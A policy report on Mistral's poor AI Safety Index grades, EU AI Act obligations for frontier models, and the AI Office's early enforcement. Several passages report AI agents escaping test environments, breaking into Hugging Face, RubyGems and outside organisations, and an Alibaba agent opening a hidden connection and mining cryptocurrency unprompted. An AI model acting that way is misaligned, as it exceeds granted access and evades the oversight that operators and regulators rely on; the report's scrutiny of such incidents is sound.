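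| Existential safety | F | No published strategy for keeping very advanced AI under control, or plan for monitoring models in internal use |
| Governance and accountability | F | Ordinary for-profit company with no published whistleblowing policy |
| Information sharing | D- | Signed voluntary codes, but dismissed extreme risks and disclosed little |

The missing framework is the most serious of these failings, because Mistral promised to publish one when it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Two years later, the institute's staff could still find no framework. Mistral has also signed the EU's Code of Practice, whose safety chapter, according to CSET, covers testing, reducing severe risks, reporting serious incidents and securing the model.

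### How far the ranking can be trusted

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot easily tell a secretive company from a careless one. Several of the Index's indicators record only whether a company has published something, and one records whether it answered the institute's survey. Mistral may test its models for dangerous capabilities without publishing the results. It does at least some safety work, since it monitored access to the preview of Large 4 and blocked malicious requests.

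Independent tests of Mistral's models avoid this problem, and most of them support the low grade. In AIR-Bench, Mistral Large 3 refused 40% of harmful requests, while every other model tested refused at least 77%. In HarmBench, which measures how well a model resists attempts to get round its safeguards, Large 3 scored 0.47 out of 1, and the next lowest score was 0.68, for DeepSeek's model. Open weights do not explain these results. Z.ai and DeepSeek also publish their weights, yet Z.ai's model refused 94% of the requests in AIR-Bench and DeepSeek's refused 78%.

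An older test supports the same conclusion. Enkrypt AI's *Multimodal Red Teaming Report* (2025) rated two of Mistral's image-reading models as very likely to produce child sexual exploitation material and dangerous information on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Enkrypt sells AI security products, so it has an interest in finding weaknesses. The models are also well over a year old, so the report is mainly useful as a historical record.

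One of Mistral's bad results seems partly due to the scoring method. Its Large 3 model had the lowest average, 0.67, on HELM Safety, a set of five tests from Stanford. Much of the deficit came from a social bias test that accepts only exact matches, on which Large 3 scored 0.14. Google's Gemini scored zero on the same test, but its published average matches its test scores only if that zero is left out. Without the bias test, Mistral's average rises to 0.81 and overtakes Z.ai's, which falls to 0.77. Large 3 also did slightly better than Claude Opus 4.7 on a test of gratuitous harm in text adventure games.

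The test results also show that the Index measures more than how models behave. Models from Google DeepMind and xAI both refused 77% of the requests in AIR-Bench, yet Google DeepMind's overall score is three times as high. The difference comes largely from work around the model, such as testing, research and rules for release. That work matters because a model can refuse every crude request and still help a skilled attacker who disguises what he wants. But the tests are a better guide than the overall score to how a model responds to harmful requests.

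The publisher is not neutral either. The institute campaigns against the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and one indicator records whether a company's staff or leaders have signed the institute's own statement calling for a ban. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that several reviewers share the institute's concerns about advanced AI. A panel sceptical of those concerns would probably have given less weight to plans for controlling future systems.

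This bias does not explain Mistral's failure. Mistral scored best in information sharing, the domain that includes the survey and the statement. If the institute removed both that domain and existential safety, Mistral would still have an F in each of the other four domains. The reviewers were not generous to any company, since even the highest score, Anthropic's, amounts to a C+.

Mistral's last place is less certain, because it is only 0.14 points behind DeepSeek. If all seven reviewers had graded every domain, each company would have received 42 grades, and raising six of Mistral's by one full letter would have closed the gap. Some reviewers skipped domains, so fewer than six changes would have been enough. Mistral could easily have finished seventh or eighth. The gap of about two full grades between Mistral and the leading laboratories is far too large to be explained by a few reviewers'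 grades.

### Mistral's defence

Mistral told Axios that the Index penalises open-source efforts. It argued that its customers can decide how to adapt and deploy the models and can add the safety controls they need. It also sees a danger in letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone else.

Outside researchers can study an open-weight model in ways that a closed developer may never permit, and the Index credits Mistral's releases with giving them deep access. Customers such as a bank and a children's charity also need different controls. But a developer can still test an open-weight model before releasing it. Customers can choose sensible controls only if they know what the model can do, and few could test it for biological weapons capabilities themselves.

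Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, doubts that AI poses extreme risks. According to the Future of Life Institute, he said in February 2026 that warnings about such risks are often a distraction, and that large companies exaggerate the risks to obtain rules that shut out smaller competitors. He considers the biggest near-term risk to be AI's influence on how people think and vote. In an earlier interview, he said there was little scientific evidence for extreme risks, including the risk that language models could help make biological weapons.

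The evidence that AI models could help people make biological or chemical weapons has become harder to dismiss. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as highly capable in biology and took extra precautions. Meta could not rule out that its Muse Spark model, without safeguards, would contribute substantially to a chemical or biological attack. These are the companies' own judgements, and Mensch is right that they have commercial interests. But Meta's leaders had for years been among the industry's most prominent sceptics about extreme risks, so Meta is unlikely to have been trying to frighten regulators.

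Mensch takes a similar view of responsibility in defence, which brings in 10 to 15% of Mistral's revenue. He argues that a defence ministry has more legitimacy than a supplier to decide how to use a model, and he promises military customers complete control over their weapons. This position would appeal to a government seeking sovereignty, but it leaves that government to find out for itself how the model fails.

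In May 2026 a hacking group called TeamPCP stole 450 repositories containing Mistral's source code and training data and threatened to leak them unless someone bought them. Mistral confirmed a breach through contaminated software tools and said its core systems and user data were unaffected. The Future of Life Institute found no public commitment from Mistral to report such incidents to governments.

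### The leading laboratories fall short too

The gap between Mistral and the leading laboratories is weak evidence of how safe the leaders are. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+ for existential safety, and Google DeepMind got a D. The reviewers found that none of the three had an explicit strategy for keeping control of the very advanced systems they are trying to build.

The leaders' testing also has gaps. None of the nine companies ran a human uplift trial on the model the institute assessed. In such a trial, one group attempts a dangerous task with the model's help and another without it, which is probably the most direct way to measure how much the model helps. Anthropic had run trials on its previous model, Opus 4.6, and a laboratory had tested an older Gemini model with novices doing real laboratory work. None of the nine commissioned independent experts to check its safety tests either.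 Some tests have also become too easy. Opus 4.7 solved 96% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, on the first attempt.

All three leading laboratories have also weakened earlier promises to stop if a model became too dangerous, and so has Meta.

| Company | Earlier promise | Current version in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause whenever its safety procedures could not keep up with its models | Delay as needed, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
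| OpenAI | Release only models with medium or lower risk after safeguards | Halt a model at the critical level until it has specified safeguards, with room to adjust if a competitor releases a risky system |
| Google DeepMind | Put development or release on hold | No such promise |
| Meta | Stop developing a model at the critical level | Continue with safeguards |

Anthropic argues that the danger depends on what every developer does, so strict measures at one company could be counterproductive if its rivals carry on. That may well be true of a single company acting alone, but if every developer waits for the others to stop, none will stop first. The reviewers thought that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. In mid-2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a pause, on condition that well-resourced companies in several countries, including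 China, stopped at the same time and could verify that the others had stopped.

Published incidents are a poor way to compare developers, because a developer that tests thoroughly and reports what goes wrong can look worse than one that tests less or reports nothing. The institute found no reports from Mistral on misuse of its models, but that is weak evidence that the models are safer.

A model that can reach the internet during a hacking test might attack a real system, so European developers that start such tests will need to run them in environments isolated from outside systems.

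### What a developer behind the frontier needs

Mistral's models trail the frontier, which is a better excuse for doing less safety work than releasing open weights is. A model adds little danger if anyone can already download a more capable one, and Mistral Large 4 trails several Chinese open-weight models. A developer behind the frontier can also learn from the leaders' results. If Anthropic finds that Opus 4.7 is far from replacing its senior researchers, a much weaker model is unlikely to be able to replace them, so its developer can reasonably skip that test and spend the money on others.

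This reasoning works only when the leader's model passes. In April 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as highly capable in biology and cybersecurity. If European models are six to twelve months behind, as Negele and colleagues estimated in 2025, they will reach that level between October 2026 and April 2027. Mistral therefore needs tests in these two fields now.

A model's general ability is also a poor predictor of any particular danger. Mistral's Large 4 came first in one of Artificial Analysis' cybersecurity tests despite its lower rank in general ability.

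A model does not have to be near the frontier to misbehave. During a training run at Alibaba, an agent with only 30 billion parameters probed internal networks, opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and diverted processors to mine cryptocurrency, all without being told to. The company's firewall, rather than the researchers training the model, raised the alarm. Large 4 has more than thirty times as many parameters, and EUROPA's model will also be far larger.

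A European developer that trails the leading laboratories could therefore leave some research on superhuman systems to richer companies, but it still needs biological and cyber tests, close monitoring of agents in training, secure machines and a way to report incidents. Much of this need not be expensive, because several of the tests the leading laboratories use are public and specialist testers already exist. Z.ai, which publishes its best models' weights, told the Future of Life Institute that it has a safety team of more than ten technical staff. That team deals mainly with immediate product safety, so it represents the minimum a European developer would need.

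### What EUROPA and SPRIND's teams could afford

The Index does not cover Europe's newer projects because the institute stopped collecting evidence before the Commission chose EUROPA and before SPRIND's ten teams were due to start. The projects' funding gives a rough idea of how much safety work they could do.

If each safety engineer cost €150,000 a year, ten would cost €3 million over two years, or about a quarter of the €12.5 million each SPRIND team would receive under an even split. A young company trying to prove that a new method works is unlikely to spend that much on safety unless its funder insists. A team could begin with one or two specialists and buy outside tests once it had a capable model. SPRIND could also set up one group of ten safety engineers for all ten teams, which would cost each team about €300,000 over the two years.

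EUROPA's prize includes computing time but no money, so Domyn and its partners have to pay for safety staff from other funds. If they run safety tests on the same computing allocation, every hour of testing leaves one hour less for training. The Commission could remove that conflict by reserving some computing time for testing.

Public research on AI safety could reduce developers' safety costs. Britain's AI Security Institute has created the Alignment Project, which funds independent research in any country. OpenAI committed $7.5 million to it in February 2026. Google DeepMind's fund for outside safety researchers distributes between $5 million and $15 million a year. These sums are small compared with the EU's spending on computers. The lower figure for Google DeepMind's fund is less than 1% of the €1 billion that the EU has committed to gigafactories.

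Government testers may be more useful to a small developer than grants. Before Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were released, the British institute tested both models for hacking ability and checked the Claude model for signs of misalignment. The Future of Life Institute found no public mention of such an outside test of Mistral Large 3. Government testing would give Mistral or EUROPA access to expertise they could not easily build themselves, and give European buyers an assessment independent of the seller.

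## What EU law requires of a European frontier model

Under the AI Act, any company that offers one of the most capable general-purpose models in the EU, wherever it is based, must test the model for severe risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Whether these duties apply to a European model depends mainly on how much computation was used to train it.

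The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but barely changed these rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, until December 2027 or August 2028. In the chapter on general-purpose models, it changed only the paragraph on how the Commission assesses codes of practice.

### How the Act classifies a model

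A general-purpose model is one that can do many different tasks competently and that other companies can build into their products. In practice, the European Commission counts any model that can generate language and took more than 10^23 FLOP to train (*General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*). The duties fall on the provider, which is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name, even free of charge. A public authority can be a provider too.

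At a minimum, every provider must keep technical documentation, give companies that build on the model the information they need, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data.

The extra safety duties apply only to models with systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the wording in force since 27 July 2026, a model is in this category if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Because these are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

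A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or of learning that its model will cross it. Since developers plan large training runs in advance, the notice will often be due before training ends. The provider can contest the presumption by showing that the model's capabilities do not present a systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission Publishes Guidelines on Obligations for General Purpose AI Models*, 2025). This may help European developers, because a model that only just crosses the threshold in 2027 will be well behind the frontier, and its developer can fairly argue that it does not match the most advanced models. The Commission can reject the argument, for instance if the model is unusually good at hacking.

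### Where EUROPA's model would fall

As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active weight for each token, so a model's design can determine whether it crosses the threshold. Training a model that uses all of its 400 billion weights on each of 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 4×10^11 × 1.5×10^13 = 3.6×10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold. If the model used only 40 billion of those weights per token, training would take a tenth as much, 3.6×10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold.

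| Weights used per token | Compute for 15 trillion tokens | Tokens needed to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 400 billion | 3.6×10^25 FLOP | 4.2 trillion |
| 100 billion | 9.0×10^24 FLOP | 17 trillion |
| 50 billion | 4.5×10^24 FLOP | 33 trillion |
| 40 billion | 3.6×10^24 FLOP | 42 trillion |

The rule works well for a real model of about this size. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B uses all of its 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on a little over 15 trillion tokens. The Austrian regulator RTR puts the model's training compute at about 3.8×10^25 FLOP, according to *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. But the rule covers only the main training run, while the legal threshold applies to cumulative compute, which includes later stages such as training on tasks with checkable answers.

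EUROPA, the consortium that won the Commission's model-building competition, must build a model with the equivalent of at least 400 billion weights, and the Commission prefers a mixture-of-experts design. These terms do not determine the model's legal status, because they do not specify how many weights it uses per token or how much text it is trained on.

The computing time EUROPA won is a better guide. It amounts to roughly 1.3×10^25 FLOP, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 3.9×10^25. If a quarter of the central estimate went on trial runs that contributed nothing to the final model, about 10^25 would be left, so the model could end up on either side of the 10^25 threshold. Domyn, which leads the consortium, could also keep it just below the threshold by training on slightly less text.

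Mistral Large 4 is more likely to be above the compute threshold. It uses about 50 billion weights per token, so it would need about 33 trillion tokens to cross the threshold in the main training run alone. Mistral's 3,800 chips could do that much computation in about eleven weeks even if they were no faster than H100s.

### How the Commission can designate a smaller model

The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as belonging to the category, either on its own initiative or after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XIII* lists the criteria, which include the number of weights, the size and quality of the training data, the kinds of input and output the model handles, its test results and the number of its users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered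 business users in the EU have access to it.

The European Commission says that the degree of autonomy or the use of tools can be decisive for models that act on their own. A European model that was mediocre overall but excellent at breaking into computer systems would be a good candidate for designation.

The user criterion suits online services better than open models. Companies can download EUROPA's weights without registering with anyone, so the Commission might struggle to count its users, even if half of Europe's software firms had adopted it. Without a count, the Commission would have to rely on tests. More detailed criteria are unlikely to arrive soon, since the Commission gave them low priority for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

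### The safety duties and the Code of Practice

Under Article 55, whose text is on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page, the provider of a model with systemic risk has four further duties:

- It must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.
- It must assess and reduce systemic risks to the EU.
- It must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible fixes.
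- It must protect the model and the machines that hold it against attack.

The Act does not specify which tests to run or how much risk is acceptable. The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice supplies much of that detail. *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026) reports that nearly a thousand interested parties took part in drafting the Code, which came out in July 2025.

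A developer that follows the chapter first writes a safety framework, which must state in advance what level of risk the developer will accept and what it will do at each level. For each model, the developer then examines at least four dangers, which are loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It tests the model, estimates the risk that remains after safeguards, and decides whether that risk is acceptable. If it is not, the developer must add safeguards or hold the model back.

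By the time of release, the developer must send the AI Office a report that explains this decision. It must also involve independent outside testers, with some exceptions, and keep monitoring the model after release. A first incident report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious security breach such as theft of the weights, and ten days for a death.

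The chapter allows lighter treatment for a model that is no riskier than one that has already gone through the full process. To qualify, the developer must know the earlier model's design and safeguards well. Mistral could compare a new model with its own older ones, but it could hardly do so with a closed American model, so being behind the frontier does not by itself excuse Mistral from testing.

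Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the whole Code (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign but has the same legal duties, and must show by other means that it meets them.

Providers can rely on a code to demonstrate compliance if the Commission considers the code adequate. However, the European Parliament and Council noted in the 2026 amendments that codes have limited legal effect and that signing one creates no presumption of compliance with the law.

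Mistral did poorly in the AI Safety Index, and the Future of Life Institute found no published safety framework. Mistral may still have met its European obligations as a signatory of the Code, which mainly requires a developer to give its framework to the AI Office and requires a public summary only where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risks. Outsiders cannot check whether it has, and a hospital choosing between Mistral and Anthropic learns little from the fact that both signed.

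### Which exemptions could cover a publicly funded model

Under the Act, a publicly funded model can be exempt from some or all of the rules only because of how it is developed, released or used, not because of its public funding.

Article 2 excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A model that a university trained on a EuroHPC machine to study how neural networks represent language would qualify, but EUROPA's would not, because EUROPA is building it for general use. Because of the word "solely", a model loses the exemption once officials or companies use it for ordinary work.

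Uuk explains that a provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence has only the copyright and training-summary duties, unless the model carries systemic risk. If EUROPA's model were trained with less than 10^25 FLOP and the Commission did not designate it, the consortium could skip the technical documentation. If the model exceeded that threshold, the consortium would have the same duties as OpenAI.

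Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* page reproduces the AI Act's broad exemption for AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. A system is a finished product, such as a targeting tool or a chat assistant. The exemption does not cover the model inside it, which is legally separate. If Mistral sells the same model to banks and to the French army, the army's use is exempt, but Mistral still has its duties as the model's provider.

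A model that a defence ministry built only for itself would almost certainly still be outside the Act, because the Act cannot affect member states' powers over national security, though the Act's wording makes this case less clear. If the police or a civilian agency later uses a military system, that system falls under the Act, according to Recital 24 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Recital 24*).

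A public model used only within government may also fall outside the Act because nobody has put it on the market. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* treats some internal use as equivalent to a release, including use in internal processes that are essential to a service for others or that affect people's rights in the EU. Other internal use is normally exempt from the duties unless the model has systemic risk, according to the Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). The exception for systemic risk comes from a recital, which helps interpret the law but is not binding in the way an article is, so a court might not uphold it.

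| Only use inside government | Model without systemic risk | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific research | Outside the Act | Outside the Act |
| Office work that affects nobody's rights | Probably outside | Probably covered, with safety duties |
| Deciding on benefits or permits | Covered, with basic duties | Covered, with safety duties |
| Defence or national security | Outside in practice | Outside in practice |

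The research exemption would therefore cover a public research model used only inside government and only for research. A large model that civil servants also used to draft letters would probably need the full safety process.

The defence exemption matters more for safety. Governments want sovereign AI partly for defence and intelligence, where a model may control weapons or carry out cyberattacks. A ministry could train a frontier model for these purposes without having to follow EU rules on testing, incident reports or security. National law could impose similar rules, but each state would then be checking its own model.

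### Whether the Act applies before release

Article 2 also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not planned trials in real-world conditions. The exclusion attracted little attention until the summer of 2026, when models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google got into real organisations' computer systems during tests.

*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes the Commission as saying that a provider's duties for a model apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". But Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel said that applying the AI Act to unreleased models raises complex questions of interpretation, because the Act is product legislation built around putting things on the market. According to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, four members of the European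 Parliament went further and argued that current rules do not apply to the testing phase. Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesman, replied that the Commission can enforce the Act from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market.

The critics' reading fits the literal wording better, since a company becomes a provider by putting a model on the market. But the notification rule supports the Commission, because a duty to report a model that will cross the threshold would make little sense if the Act did not apply before release. The Commission's reading is therefore reasonable for a model that its developer intends to sell, and the developer has good reason to cooperate because it wants to sell in the EU. The Act would be much harder to apply to a company that kept its strongest model for internal research, wherever it was based.

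This uncertainty also affects the gigafactories. A customer could train a model above the threshold there, use it internally for months and give agents based on it access to the internet. The gigafactory's operator could set safety conditions in its contract without waiting for a court to settle what the Act covers.

### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, ask for safeguards or the model's withdrawal, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

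WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) says that, before the enforcement powers took effect, the AI Office said it would rather start with "technical compliance dialogues", which are informal discussions with developers. It also prepared for more formal work. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that it was adding 38 people and had opened a channel for whistleblowers. The AI Office appointed Professor Abate, a specialist in verifying and controlling AI systems, as its lead scientific adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

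The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in dealings with the office. Another account gives 29 August, but the press reported the requests on the 26th. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. The Commission did not name the companies, so it is not public whether Mistral was among them.

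One set of the European Commission's questions covered security, independent testing and the monitoring of models after release. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, another set went to companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not taken part in the informal dialogues. These requests come before any formal investigation.

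In July, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations. Both companies told the Commission about the incidents before they became public, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The AI Office considered the documents they volunteered insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which draws on a Euronews article.

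OpenAI's models had also left their testing environment in May and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. According to Soares, the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had not submitted the report the Act required. The reporting duty already applied in May, but the Commission could not yet fine anyone for breaking it.

By early December the Commission had announced no fine, recall or market restriction against a general-purpose model, but four months is a short time for a case of this kind. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares the AI Office with the Commission team that enforces the EU's law on online platforms. That team opened proceedings against TikTok, Meta and others, but none of these early cases led to a fine during the first year. The AI Office has used information requests sooner than its stated preference for dialogue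 suggested, though it has not yet shown that it will act on the answers.

The office may also be too small. It has about 125 staff for all its work, according to The New Indian Express. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, and the researcher Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin both said it needed more people and technical expertise. Pandit also told Soares that a developer can respond to a restriction by saying it has shut down the model and moved on to another. He suggested that regulators make clear which safeguards they could demand, such as cutting a model off from the internet until its developer fixes the problem.

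### How the duties compare with those for an American model

Formally, the same safety duties apply to a European frontier model as to an American one sold in Europe. Neither the 10^25 threshold nor Article 55 depends on where the developer is based. Mistral and its main American competitors have also signed the same safety chapter. An American provider has one extra administrative duty, to appoint a representative in the EU.

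In practice, the AI Office has more power over a European developer than over a foreign one. The 2026 amendments let its officials enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records and question staff when they investigate an AI system that the company built on its own model, such as a chat assistant. Mistral's main offices, engineers and computers are within their reach, but most of Anthropic's are not. A foreign government also could not easily stop the AI Office from testing a European model, whereas US export controls helped delay the EU's tests of Anthropic's Mythos by months.

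The maximum fine is also a larger share of turnover for a smaller company. A developer with a turnover of €400 million could be fined up to €15 million, or 3.75% of turnover, while one with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion, or 3%.

A European model would face weaker duties if it stayed below the threshold, as EUROPA's might. That difference reflects the model's size rather than its nationality, and it is defensible as long as the Commission designates smaller models that prove dangerous. The Commission is reviewing the threshold and may change it. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to cross the current threshold within months.

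There is a good technical case for raising the threshold, since 10^25 FLOP no longer distinguishes the most advanced models. But *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold partly to lighten the burden on their own companies. If it rose to 10^26 FLOP, even the highest estimate for EUROPA would be well below it, while Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 would still be five times the threshold. Europe's public model would then have no automatic safety duties, and the Commission would have to decide whether to impose them on a project it had chosen and paid for.

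## The Commission as promoter and supervisor of European AI

The Commission chose EUROPA and gives it computing time, but would also have to investigate if the model broke the rules. A conflict of interest exists when someone who has to judge impartially also has a stake in the result, whether or not the stake changes the judgement. The Commission's stake in EUROPA is political rather than financial. If the model came out late or the Commission had to withdraw it, the officials who backed it would have to explain the failure.

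The conflict would matter most in decisions that leave room for judgement, such as whether to designate EUROPA's model if it fell just below 10^25 FLOP, or to exempt it if it were just above. A strict decision would delay the Commission's own project and make it more expensive.

The same stake gives the Commission some reason to be careful, since an accident with a model it had supported would embarrass it more than an accident with an American model. But officials are probably under more pressure to favour an early release, because a delay is visible at once, while an accident is uncertain and may come years later.

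### One office with two jobs

The AI Office has had the job of both promoting and supervising AI from the start. The *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) requires it to investigate possible infringements by developers of general-purpose models and to help prepare the Commission's decisions on them. It also requires the office to support the "accelerated development, roll-out and use" of trustworthy AI that makes Europe more competitive, and to cooperate with EuroHPC, which supplies EUROPA's computers.

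The office has six units, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office* page. EUbusiness reports that Regulation and Compliance contributes to investigations and sanctions, AI Safety looks for systemic risks and ways to test for them, and Excellence in AI and Robotics funds research and development. The other three units deal with innovation policy, AI for social purposes, and health. The office also runs the Expert Forum for the Frontier AI Initiative, where European developers and investors advise it.

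This division into units is the only separation that the founding Decision and the office's page describe. The Decision does not give enforcement its own budget or limit contact between the officials who fund developers and those who investigate them. All six units belong to DG CONNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy, and work under its annual plan. The office's running costs come from the AI section of the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund that also pays for AI adoption. EU staff rules forbid officials to handle cases in which they have a personal interest, but this does not cover an interest in promoting European AI, which is an official duty.

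Henna Virkkunen is the Commission vice-president responsible for both promoting and supervising European AI. She praised EUROPA in June, and when enforcement began in August she warned that the most advanced models "create risks on an entirely new scale", according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

Safety staff are a minority in the Commission's AI Office. Virkkunen told the European Parliament that more than 40 of its over 140 staff worked in the AI Safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly lower figure for the unit that evaluates models.

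Sovereignty aims also complicate the supervision of foreign developers. The Expert Forum counted "regulatory strength" among the assets Europe could use to secure access to foreign models. If the Commission followed that advice, it would be bargaining with the companies it inspects. A regulator that wants early access to Anthropic's next cyber model has a reason to treat Anthropic leniently, or to threaten it with an investigation that the evidence does not justify.

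### How a champion could weaken the rules

Critics of national champions argue that a government acquires a stake in a home developer's success, and the developer gains access to ministers, who then soften the rules. The first step is easy to confirm in Europe, where Germany is taking a stake with special rights in Cohere and the Commission has given EUROPA a prize.

The best evidence for the second step is from 2023, when Parliament and Council were negotiating the AI Act. Fortune (2023) reported that Aleph Alpha had money from SAP and Bosch and the enthusiastic support of the German government. Cédric O, a former French digital minister and a co-founder of Mistral, led its lobbying.

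On 9 November 2023, governments in a technical committee of the Council opposed any rules for foundation models, as general-purpose models were then called. Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) attributes the sudden change of position by Germany, France and Italy to pressure from their national AI companies.

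Later that month Euractiv (2023) reported on a joint paper in which the three governments asked for codes of conduct, initially without penalties. According to Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*, they argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI rather than in the technology itself. This argument is reasonable for a model that sorts letters but weak for one that can find and exploit software flaws for anyone who asks. Fortune pointed out that the plan would have covered ChatGPT when used for high-risk purposes but not GPT-4, the model behind it. Lobbying by two small European companies could therefore have spared OpenAI most of the regulatory burden too.

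The third step mostly failed. On 8 December Parliament and Council reached a political agreement on the Act, which contains binding duties for general-purpose models, backed by fines. The three governments may still have had some influence, because the Act lets developers use codes of practice to show compliance and gave the Commission no power to fine them until August 2026. But lawmakers often phase in complicated laws, so the delay alone is weak evidence of that influence.

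The AI Now Institute notes that by September 2024 Aleph Alpha was moving away from training its own models. If the German government had secured the weaker rules it wanted in 2023, they would have remained in place after the reason for them was gone.

Mistral tried again in July 2025, when it joined more than 40 other large European companies, including ASML and Airbus, in an open letter asking for a two-year pause in the Act. They wanted the pause to cover the duties for general-purpose models, which were due to begin that August. The Commission refused, and the duties began on time.

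A champion can also influence how officials interpret a law without any change to its text. The AI Now Institute observes that European developers sell compliance and trust as advantages over their American rivals. They therefore have little reason to want the Act abolished, but would benefit if the Commission interpreted it in ways that suit their products. *EU launches strategy to foster ‘sovereign’ AI ecosystem*, by the newsletter EU AI Policy Monitor, warned that industry could capture the Apply AI Alliance, a forum through which the Commission consults on its AI strategy, though this warning is not evidence that industry has done so.

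### What the AI Omnibus changed

The AI Omnibus is the package of amendments to the AI Act that Parliament and Council agreed on 7 May 2026. According to the law firm Cooley, it grew out of complaints from industry and member states that companies could not prepare for the high-risk rules because the technical standards for showing compliance were not ready. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the original proposal, presents the changes as part of a programme to make Europe more competitive and reduce the regulatory burden. The AI Office's page lists the Omnibus among its initiatives for promoting AI, although the package amends the law that the office enforces.

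The final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect in late July.

| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as screening job applicants | Rules from August 2026 | Rules from 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Rules from August 2027 | Rules from 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery | AI Act applies directly | Equivalent requirements under machinery law by August 2028 |
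| Machine-readable marks on AI-made content, for systems already on sale | August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or of children | No specific ban | Ban from 2 December 2026 |
| Safety duties for models with systemic risk | In force since August 2025 | Unchanged |

In the chapter on general-purpose models, the Omnibus left the duties unchanged and removed only the Commission's power to approve a code of practice through a formal legal act. The Commission must now publish its assessment of whether a code is adequate. This makes it slightly harder to turn the Code into something like binding law, but it does not excuse any developer from testing a model.

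The package also gives relief to "small mid-cap" companies, which have fewer than 750 staff and either a yearly turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For many breaches involving AI systems, their maximum fine is now the lower of €15 million and 3% of turnover, so a company with a turnover of €100 million would face a fine of at most €3 million instead of €15 million. The lower maximum does not apply to the separate fines for developers of general-purpose models. A young European developer that makes both a chat assistant and the model inside it would therefore benefit only as the maker of the assistant.

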